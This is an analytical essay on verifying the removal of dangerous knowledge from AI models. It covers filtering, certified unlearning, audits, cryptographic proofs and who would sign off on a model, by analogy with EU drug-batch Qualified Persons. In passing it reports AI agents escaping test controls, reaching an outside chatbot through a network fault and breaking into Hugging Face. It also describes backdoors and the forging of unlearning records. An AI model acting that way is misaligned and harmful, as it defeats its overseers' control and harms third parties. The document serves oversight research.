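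Filtering seems to work better on facts than on skills. A model cannot work out a bacterium's exact growth temperature by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress precise facts because they come from a small share of the documents. They contrast such facts with general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can show without specific knowledge. Earlier experiments on filtering out toxic text had disappointing results.

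The knowledge needed to exploit software is scattered throughout the text that a filter permits. A model can also run an attempt, see the program crash and try again thousands of times in an afternoon, so reinforcement learning can build skill that no document contains. Feedback in biology is slower because it usually requires a laboratory, where a culture may take days to grow.

The two studies used different kinds of test, which is one reason their results don't show that filtering works for biology and fails for computer security. O'Brien and colleagues asked mainly closed-book questions. By Maier's account, Moonshot gave its model the program's source code and a short hint, which made the test open-book. The filtered biology models also did well on an open-book test. A closed-book test of details about particular software flaws might show that Moonshot's filter had removed a good deal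 of knowledge.

Some dangerous biology also depends more on skill than on facts. Working out why an experiment failed, or adapting a published method to different equipment, draws on general laboratory knowledge that no developer would want to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' models were too weak to show whether a filtered model could rebuild such skills. Even the unfiltered model scored only 43% on the biology questions, and it was not trained to carry out long tasks. A present-day frontier model reasons far better, so it could probably work out more from an ordinary virology textbook.

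A developer could test what filtering removed by giving a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same hazardous tasks, first without help and then with the relevant papers in the prompt. If the performance gap closes once both models have the papers, the filter removed facts but left the skill intact. For an open-weight model, the filter's value would then depend on how hard those papers are to get. If the gap was small in both tests, the developer's filtering records would provide almost no evidence about the hazard, however complete they were.

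## Unlearning algorithms certified by mathematical proof

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), writing about deletion requests under privacy law, argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove a deletion by examining the resulting model. In their view, an auditor can check only that the company ran a suitable algorithm. Their argument weighs against responding to the limits of filtering records by ignoring the records and testing only the model. Other researchers have designed unlearning algorithms with mathematical proofs. If those proofs were good enough, a regulator could certify the procedure alone, much as in parametric release.

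### One weight, two histories

At each training step, the program takes a small group of examples, called a minibatch, calculates how each would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different minibatches can produce the same average, and so change the weights in the same way.

In a simple example, a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the minibatch's average. If the minibatch is 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5 and the weight moves to 2.5. The person who supplied the 9 then asks the company to delete it. A minibatch of 3, 5 and 7 also averages 5, so the company can leave the model unchanged and claim that it used those numbers instead. Nobody can refute this from the weight, because training on 3, 5 and 7 would also have moved it to 2.5.

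A training log doesn't prove that a model was trained without the deleted record either. Even if the log lists the minibatch, the settings, and the weights before and after every step, and an auditor repeats some of the steps, the false entry in which 3, 5 and 7 move the weight from 0 to 2.5 passes the check. Thudi and colleagues call this kind of substitution "forging". The company is well placed to do it because it already has the true log and only needs to replace the steps that used the deleted record.

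In a real network, two minibatches will almost never change every weight by exactly the same amount. But an auditor has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Averages over large minibatches also tend to be similar. Under certain assumptions about how the company collects its data, Thudi and colleagues prove that the probability of a successful forgery approaches 1 as the minibatches grow.

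They also tried forging training steps on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For steps that had used a particular image, they drew random minibatches without that image and kept the one with the closest effect on the weights. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the forged step typically ended within about a millionth of a unit of the true weights. They forged a sample of single steps, not a complete log, and left language models to later work.

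The argument rules out using the weights, or a log that the company wrote itself, to prove that a record was absent from the training data. Convincing evidence that a record was present is still possible. If a model completes a random 40-digit number that appeared in only one document, it could not plausibly have learned the number from other documents.

Forging also matters less for dangerous knowledge than for privacy. Someone who requested a deletion may care a great deal whether the company used the 9. But two models with identical weights behave identically under every test and attack, so a regulator worried about weapons can treat them as equally dangerous regardless of how they were trained. The argument is therefore a strong objection to certifying deletion from the weights, but a much weaker one to testing a model for hazards.

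### Exact deletion

An unlearning algorithm is exact if it gives the same result as retraining without the deleted data. Because training is partly random, "the same result" means that both procedures produce each possible model with the same probability. Filtering before training automatically meets this standard for every document the filter removes.

Some simple models allow a shortcut. If a model is the average of 40 numbers and the company has stored their sum, 200, it can delete a 10 by computing (200 − 10)/39. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to image classifiers. They design the first layers by hand before looking at any data and calculate the last layer from stored sums.

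The training procedure also makes choices, such as which label to give an unlabelled image, and a deletion can change a close choice. The unlearning algorithm therefore calculates how much the deletion can change the scores and rechecks only the choices where the winning option leads by less than that amount. Across 2,400 deletion requests, the result always matched full retraining, apart from rounding errors.

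Providing the guarantee reduced accuracy. The classifier with hand-designed layers labelled only 49% of images correctly on a standard ten-category test. A version built on a public pretrained network reached 98%, but its guarantee did not cover that network's training data.

*Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) describes a scheme for language models that has the same limit. The developer fine-tunes separate add-on layers on separate parts of the data, and retrains only the affected layers after a deletion request. This can exactly remove the influence of a fine-tuning document, but not what the model learned in pretraining, which includes most of its virology.

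### What ε promises

Certified unlearning asks for a close match with retraining instead of an exact one. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $R$ a reference model made without the forget set. For every set $S$ of possible models, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R \in S] + \delta, \qquad \Pr[R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U \in S] + \delta.$$

$S$ can stand for any property, such as "gives the bacterium's growth temperature after an hour of fine-tuning". Each probability is how often a model would have that property if the developer repeated the procedure many times with fresh randomness. No property may be much more or less common among unlearned models than among reference models. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

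Suppose ε is 1, δ is 0.00001, and 10% of reference models have the property. Since $e^1$ is about 2.72, at most about 27% of unlearned models can have it. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as ε grows, with δ set to zero. In the last column, an auditor receives either an unlearned model or a reference model, with equal probability, and must identify which it is.

| ε | Largest ratio | If 10% of reference models have a property, the most unlearned models that can | Auditor's best chance of guessing right |
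|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.996% | 99.995% |

A guarantee with a small ε gives a regulator broader assurance than relearning tests could, however many were run, because the inequality holds for every property of the model. These properties include whether the model reveals the fact when someone prompts it, fine-tunes it, reads its activations or uses an attack that has not yet been invented.

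### Noise and its price

Most algorithms with such a guarantee need assumptions that neural networks break. The usual one is that the training loss is convex, which roughly means that it forms a single valley with one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many valleys. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid the assumption by adding noise. In one version of their method, the developer does the following:

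1. Treat the whole list of weights as an arrow, and shorten it if it is longer than a set limit.
2. Compute an ordinary training step on the retained data, and limit the length of that step too.
3. Apply the step and add random noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proof gives the desired ε and δ.
5. Fine-tune on the retained data without noise, to repair the damage.

To see why this works, imagine starting once from the original model and once from a model that never saw the forget set. The first step limits how far apart the two can be. The noise then blurs the difference until nobody can reliably tell which model the process started from. None of the later steps uses the forget set, so they cannot bring the lost information back. It is enough for the noise on each weight to have variance

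$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+C_1\gamma T)^2,$$

where $C_0$ is the limit on the starting weights, $C_1$ the limit on each step, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $T$ the number of noisy steps. Halving ε doubles the typical size of the noise. Spreading the process over more steps reduces the noise needed at each one, but only up to a point, because every extra step on the retained data can also push the two models apart.

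A second version also shrinks all the weights at every step, which lowers the noise further. Koloskova and colleagues show one run of this version on a network with about 20,000 weights. They limited the vector of starting weights to a length of 20 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each weight. One round of noise then has a length of about $0.25\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or 35, which is longer than the weight vector it is added to. Accuracy fell almost to zero and recovered during the final fine-tuning.

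The researchers take the quick recovery as a sign that useful information survived, but at the published settings the method seems rather close to starting again. The update rule halves every weight at each of the 30 noisy steps, leaving about a billionth of its original value.

The savings in their experiments were modest where accuracy was highest. To reach 30% accuracy on an image test, noisy fine-tuning needed three or four passes through the data, compared with six for retraining. To reach 50%, it needed 23 or 24 passes instead of 30. On a harder test with a larger network, for which the researchers certified only three new layers on top of a frozen public model, noisy fine-tuning needed 32 passes and retraining needed 34. A language model's developer wants nearly all the original performance back, so noisy fine-tuning might save little computation.

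This gets worse in larger models because, if the noise on each weight stays the same, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight gives a length of about 22,000. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that their method will be harder to use on very large models.

The noise this method needs does not depend on how many records the developer deletes, which is an advantage for a large subject such as virology. The main alternative adds noise throughout the original training so that no single record has much influence, but this protection weakens as the number of deleted records grows. On the harder test, the alternative never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with the much looser guarantee of ε = 50.

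### Auditing the proofs

A proof holds only if the algorithm runs as written and its stated assumptions are met, much as the calculation for steam holds only if the cycle reached its temperature. Audits can catch cases where these conditions fail. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) describe one such audit in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. They divide part of the data into batches, train a model on a random half of those batches plus the rest of the data, and make it unlearn that half. A program then tries to identify the unlearned batches from the resulting model. If the program does better than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. The program's success rate also gives a lower limit on the true ε.

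The audit's clearest result concerns a Hessian-based method, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the forget set changed the weights and then subtracts that change. Its certificate is valid when the loss is convex. On an image network, whose loss is not convex, the audit put ε at 142.5 or more. At that value the permitted ratio has 62 digits, so the guarantee is worthless. The audit's ε was lower for methods that had never claimed a guarantee, at about 80 for both fine-tuning on the retained data and training the model to do worse on the forget set.

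A variant of noisy fine-tuning passed, with a lower limit near zero. But the limit stayed near zero even when the researchers weakened the claimed guarantee to ε = 100,000, so the audit apparently could not tell a good certificate from a meaningless one. In this part of the study, the program had to identify which three of six large batches the model had learned. With only 20 possible answers and 100 runs, the highest limit the audit could have reported under the paper's formula was about 3.2, even if the program had guessed right every time.

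The calculation also assumes δ is zero, while the certificates allow a small δ. Two of the three researchers helped develop noisy fine-tuning, so an independent audit would be useful.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, tested ten methods on six datasets. As in the other audit, Hessian methods and the related Fisher methods failed, even with a formal certificate. A likely reason is that the assumption of convexity does not hold. The two audits' results differ on simple fine-tuning on the retained data, which Ye and colleagues found could work.

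Simple fine-tuning also failed a Google team's test, as Ribero (2026) reports in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*. The team first showed that the usual comparison with a retrained model is too strict. A model properly retrained without the data can fail it simply because the two training runs used different minibatch sizes. The team therefore tested whether the unlearned model's outputs are closer to those of a retrained model or to those of the original. Only a method that trains the model on random labels passed, though the team used simplified versions of all the methods and did not intend to rank them.

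"Closer to the retrained model" is a low standard for dangerous knowledge, since a model slightly more than halfway from the original to the retrained one would pass. The test also requires a retrained model, which few developers of a flagship model could afford to produce.

All these audits are better at refuting a claim than at confirming one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when an auditor sees only outputs. For any model, they can build a second one with identical outputs that also contains all the internal features the model had before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero. An auditor could not tell the two apart by asking questions, but anyone with the weights could read the hidden features.

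Audits based on outputs also put privacy at risk. Tang and colleagues consider a dishonest company that applies only part of the unlearning update, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the remaining data. They prove that, for models with a convex loss, queries that can expose the incomplete update also reveal whether particular records are among the data the company kept. Their experiments suggest that the same problem arises with other models. The risk is probably acceptable if the auditor is a government inspector with a duty of confidentiality, but it is a stronger objection to letting competitors or the public run the audit.

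### Proving that the company ran the algorithm

A perfect unlearning algorithm protects nobody if the company didn't run it. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), even retraining from scratch "cannot demonstrate unlearning to an external observer", so developers have to design their systems to produce evidence. Thudi and colleagues recommend verifiable computation, in which the company produces evidence that it carried out a stated calculation on stated data. Tang and colleagues describe two ways to do this for unlearning, using either protected hardware or cryptographic proofs.

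The cryptographic version usually relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it. The company first publishes a commitment to its training data and model, which keeps both hidden but prevents the company from changing them later. It then proves that training on that data, without the deleted records, produced that model.

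This does not prevent forging on its own, because the company could first search for a suitable replacement minibatch and then give a valid proof that it trained on that minibatch. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses publicly verifiable randomness to select the minibatches, so the company cannot choose them. Forging is still possible if the training data contains a near-duplicate of the deleted record, because a minibatch with the duplicate has almost the same effect on the model as one with the original. *zkUnlearner* therefore also requires the company to prove how similar the other records' effects on the model are to the deleted record's, so that an auditor can flag suspicious records.

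The larger obstacle is computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network. Even if proving a language model's training step took no longer, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Proving an unlearning run of 1,000 steps would take about ten days at the same rate, so proofs of unlearning might become practical well before proofs of pretraining. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

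Their own system instead proves how a finished model scores. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, then proves the score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations on a 512-token text took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

The order of events is the most useful part for a regulator, because a developer cannot tune a model to unseen questions. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a developer can exploit a fixed set of test data. They manipulated the training data and obtained a valid cryptographic certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scored below 30% on fresh examples of the same kind.

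Liang and colleagues' proof is still about the outcome, so a hazard test that misses suppressed knowledge would miss it here too. The system also runs on a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. Rounding can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, so a regulator would have to check that this copy behaves like the model the developer ships.

For the unlearning step alone, a regulator may be able to rely on a rerun by outside inspectors instead of cryptography. The inspectors would need to choose the random seed themselves, after the developer had committed to the starting model and the data. The developer would have to trust the inspectors with its secrets, as drug companies already do.

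### When the forget set is not the only source

Even if a regulator had a sound algorithm, a small ε and proof that the developer ran the algorithm, the certificate would still compare the unlearned model with a reference model trained on everything outside the forget set. That reference model might be able to state the dangerous fact.

For example, suppose 40 documents in the training text give a bacterium's growth temperature and the developer has found only 30 of them. A model trained on the other ten might still learn the temperature. If 90% of reference models give the right answer, then after exact unlearning 90% of unlearned models will too. With certified unlearning at ε = 1, the share that get it wrong can rise from 10% to at most about 27%, so at least 73% must still get it right. Because the inequality works in both directions, the certificate is good evidence here that the knowledge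 remains.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed this effect in an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer. The model had learned the backdoor from poisoned training images, and the researchers assumed that the company had found only 10% of them. Retraining without those images removed their influence exactly, but the attack still worked 76–100% of the time because the model learned the same backdoor from the remaining poisoned images.

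A quick edit to one layer, with no formal guarantee, reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. But the earlier layers still detected the pattern, and one to ten more training steps restored the backdoor. The company would have had to choose between a genuine deletion that left the behaviour in place and an edit that only suppressed it.

Text offers more ways to relearn something than poisoned images do. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a supposedly forgotten fact can persist through related information. Koloskova and colleagues state that their guarantee covers particular training examples, and they treat removing whole topics as a separate line of research.

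A developer could try to close the gap by putting every relevant document in the forget set, but finding those documents is the same problem that limits filtering. The proof does not help find them, because the theorem holds for any forget set, however badly it was chosen.

Deleting data is nearly equivalent to removing knowledge when the developer can list every source of that knowledge. Suppose a contractor accidentally uploads an unpublished laboratory protocol, and the developer can trace every copy in the training text. Certified deletion of those copies would be good evidence that the model no longer contains the protocol's details, as long as it could not infer them from published research.

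## Who signs for a drug batch and who would sign for a model

Even if a developer lists every source of some dangerous knowledge, someone has to confirm that the list is complete and take responsibility if a missing source is found. For medicines, EU law gives this kind of responsibility to the Qualified Person (QP) who certifies the batch. AI companies have internal reviewers and outside testers, but none of them certifies that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

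### How someone becomes a Qualified Person

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires every company licensed to make medicines to have the services of at least one qualified person (QP). A QP must have completed at least four years of university study in one of six fields, such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and the course must cover twelve basic subjects, including analytical chemistry, microbiology and toxicology. The candidate then needs two years of practical work at licensed manufacturers, analysing medicines and carrying out other quality tests. A longer degree shortens this period, to six months after a six-year course.

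Other people can do nearly all the checking, but the Qualified Person (QP) has to certify each batch personally. The European Union leaves enforcement to its member states, which may use administrative measures or put QPs under a professional code of conduct. A state may also suspend a QP as soon as proceedings begin, before any finding of wrongdoing. The penalty for a careless signature therefore depends on the country, but a suspended QP cannot certify any batches.

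### Paid by the manufacturer

Companies choose and pay their own QPs. Some employ them and others hire them on contract, since the law requires only that the company have a QP's services. An owner with the right qualifications may act as the company's QP.

A QP's independence rests mainly on the rule that nobody can sell the batch without the QP's signature. The company must also provide the facilities the QP needs, and must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces its QP unexpectedly. A manager who dismisses a QP for refusing a batch can expect questions from an inspector. A separate 2019 EU law protects workers who report breaches of medicines rules. An employer that dismisses a worker after such a report must prove that it had a different reason.

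This protection is fairly weak. The directive doesn't stop a company from dismissing its QP, and a company that wants a more accommodating QP can let the current one's contract expire. A company with several QPs can give a doubtful batch to the least demanding of them. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a QP who gives in to pressure makes the same entry in the register as one who was satisfied.

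The threat of discipline counteracts the employer's pressure to certify. A QP may lose the employer's goodwill by refusing a good batch, but may lose the right to practise by certifying a bad one. That threat is probably strong enough for most batches, since a refusal usually means the company loses one batch out of many.

### A second examination by the state

A batch of vaccine or of medicine made from human blood may need a check by a state laboratory as well as approval by the company's own signatory. The European Union lets a member state require the company to send samples from each batch to the laboratory, which has 60 days to examine them before the batch goes on sale. This procedure, called official control authority batch release, covers live vaccines, vaccines for infants and for public immunisation programmes, some vaccines made with new technology, and products derived from blood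 or plasma.

The company sends the samples with a summary of how it made and tested the batch. The laboratory reviews the summary and repeats selected tests, such as measuring a vaccine's potency. For a blood product, it also checks the pooled plasma for signs of viruses such as HIV and hepatitis C. If everything is in order, the laboratory issues a certificate that other EU countries accept without examining the batch again. The QP still has to certify the batch.

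Vaccines and blood products come from living material, so their batches vary more than batches of tablets do. A bad batch of vaccine can also reach many healthy children before anyone notices, as Cutter Laboratories' vaccine did in 1955.

A second laboratory is useful to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose the company's laboratory and the state laboratory each miss one faulty batch in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one faulty batch in a hundred gets past both. But if both use the same test and it cannot detect a particular fault, the second laboratory will miss that fault too.

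A government laboratory that repeated a developer's relearning test would catch a misreported result but miss any knowledge the test cannot reveal. Missed knowledge is the bigger worry because no assay directly measures a model's hazard, so the laboratory would need to devise its own attacks.

The closest existing arrangement is testing by the British and American government institutes, which examined Moonshot's Kimi models for hacking ability. The institutes have the expertise to act as a state laboratory, but developers in those countries do not have to pass their tests before releasing a model.

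### OpenAI's reviews

Among the companies' own arrangements, OpenAI's release reviews look most like batch certification. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

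OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage. During research, it keeps the model in a sealed environment and monitors it. Once staff start using the model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour. Before public release, OpenAI adds further tests, and outside organisations also test its most capable models.

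OpenAI has shown that it can stop work when something goes wrong. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI wants to support such decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This rule would resemble the drug maker's validation protocol. But the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

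The biggest difference from a QP's certificate is that OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers, whereas a drug company's chief executive cannot sell a batch the QP hasn't certified. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, but the November document still gives the advisers and the committee similar roles.

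The reviews also have a different purpose from a certificate of knowledge removal. OpenAI uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, and it offers a specialised life-science model, Rosalind, to researchers it has vetted. Its reviewers could therefore approve a model that contains a great deal of dangerous biological knowledge, provided the safeguards around it worked.

### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

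Outside organisations have started to check the companies' arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its argument consists of eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument on behalf of METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would detect the risk if it were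 higher.

Limited capability is a weak basis for a lasting certificate, because the next model will probably be more capable. A reviewer who relied on limited capability would have to start again with each release, even if the company had followed the same procedure.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, something like a QP certifying a batch from the factory's summary without the batch records. Even so, that version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during its checks, but a signatory should not have to depend on the company's restraint.

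METR obtained better terms for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The section covers AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic shared the private report and extensive private data. It could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither review considered whether any knowledge had been removed from a model.

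### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a case for process evidence that a drug inspector would recognise. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that checks on a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

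In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months to examine training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

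The access is narrower than some researchers had expected. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal Slack. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

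Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, while a QP's short certificate gives no such explanation. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The assessors cannot stop a release, though they can publish a worrying result.

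Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience testing models, and the company must give them adequate access and time. The code exempts a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed.

Another exception lets the company go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it searched early and found none, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. A drug company that could not find a QP would have to keep its batch in quarantine. Under the code, the company also judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and nobody has to certify that dangerous knowledge is absent.

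### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer who can be overruled may also worry about being fired. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from 9 October, reports incompatible accounts from the two sides of one such case.

OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations further.

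Korbak said OpenAI gave the manner of communicating with METR as the reason. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the researchers' letter, carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

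The published statements do not show who is right. None of the three was a signatory, but anyone asked to sign for a model would want to know in advance what they could tell an outside evaluator and who would review a dismissal. Written rules on both would also protect the company if an employee did mishandle its secrets.

Existing law only partly protects the people who review AI models. California's 2025 frontier AI law forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager with power to act. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A drug company must tell its regulator when it unexpectedly replaces a Qualified Person (QP), but no rule requires an AI company to do the same when it replaces the person who reviews its models.

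### What a model's signatory would need

The table lists the main things a signatory for knowledge removal would need, alongside what QPs have and what exists for models as of December 2026.

| Requirement | QP for a drug batch | Signatory for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Samples and laboratory results | Some employees can use the weights; outsiders need an agreement |
| Records | Full batch records | Training logs exist, but the company decides who sees them |
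| Failed tests | The company must investigate them before certification | No rule requires a list of every failed run |
| Power to withhold release | No sale without a certificate | Company leaders decide |
| Protection | The regulator learns of an unexpected replacement; whistleblower law | Whistleblower law only |
| Qualification | Set subjects and practical experience | None |

Access is the easiest of these to arrange. A signatory who could only query the model through the public interface could not run a relearning test. The signatory would also need the results from every unlearning run, including those the developer discarded. An employee could get all of this as soon as the company's leaders agreed.

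A model's signatory would find it harder to withhold release than a QP does, even if the law gave both the same power. A QP who refuses one batch may be able to certify another the next week, but refusing to sign for a model could delay the company's main product for months. The pressure to sign would therefore be much greater, and it would be greatest when a leak in the data filter meant retraining the whole model.

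An outside evaluator would feel this pressure less than an employee but would understand the developer's records less well and could more easily miss something. The arrangement for vaccines uses both, and it would suit open-weight models because nobody can recall them. An employee would certify the procedure and the developer's tests, and a state laboratory would attack a copy of the model before the developer published it. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the employee's certificate might be enough at first, provided the regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model.

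The missing qualification would take longest to create. A signatory would need to understand how models are trained, the statistics of the tests and how unlearned knowledge can return. They would also need to know enough about the dangerous subject to judge how useful a recovered fact would be. Few people know both virology and machine learning that well. A signatory could delegate the virology but would still need agreed standards for judging the delegate's work. California legislators have proposed a bill on standards for AI auditors and another on independent safety assessments, and OpenAI has supported both. Such laws could establish a profession but would not produce the science it needs.

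Experience would be scarce too. A QP at a busy factory might handle several hundred batches in two years, while somebody at an AI company might see only a few flagship releases in that time. Most people with any such experience work for the few companies whose models they would have to judge.

Practice on test models could make up some of the difference. Examiners could measure a candidate's miss rate with the same mixture of clean and deliberately contaminated models that they would use to measure a test's. They could set a new exam every year as researchers found new ways to recover knowledge. Keeping up to date would matter more than it does for QPs, because the basic chemistry of a tablet changes slowly. Someone who learned in early 2024 to trust RMU's test scores would have been badly out of date by the end of that year.
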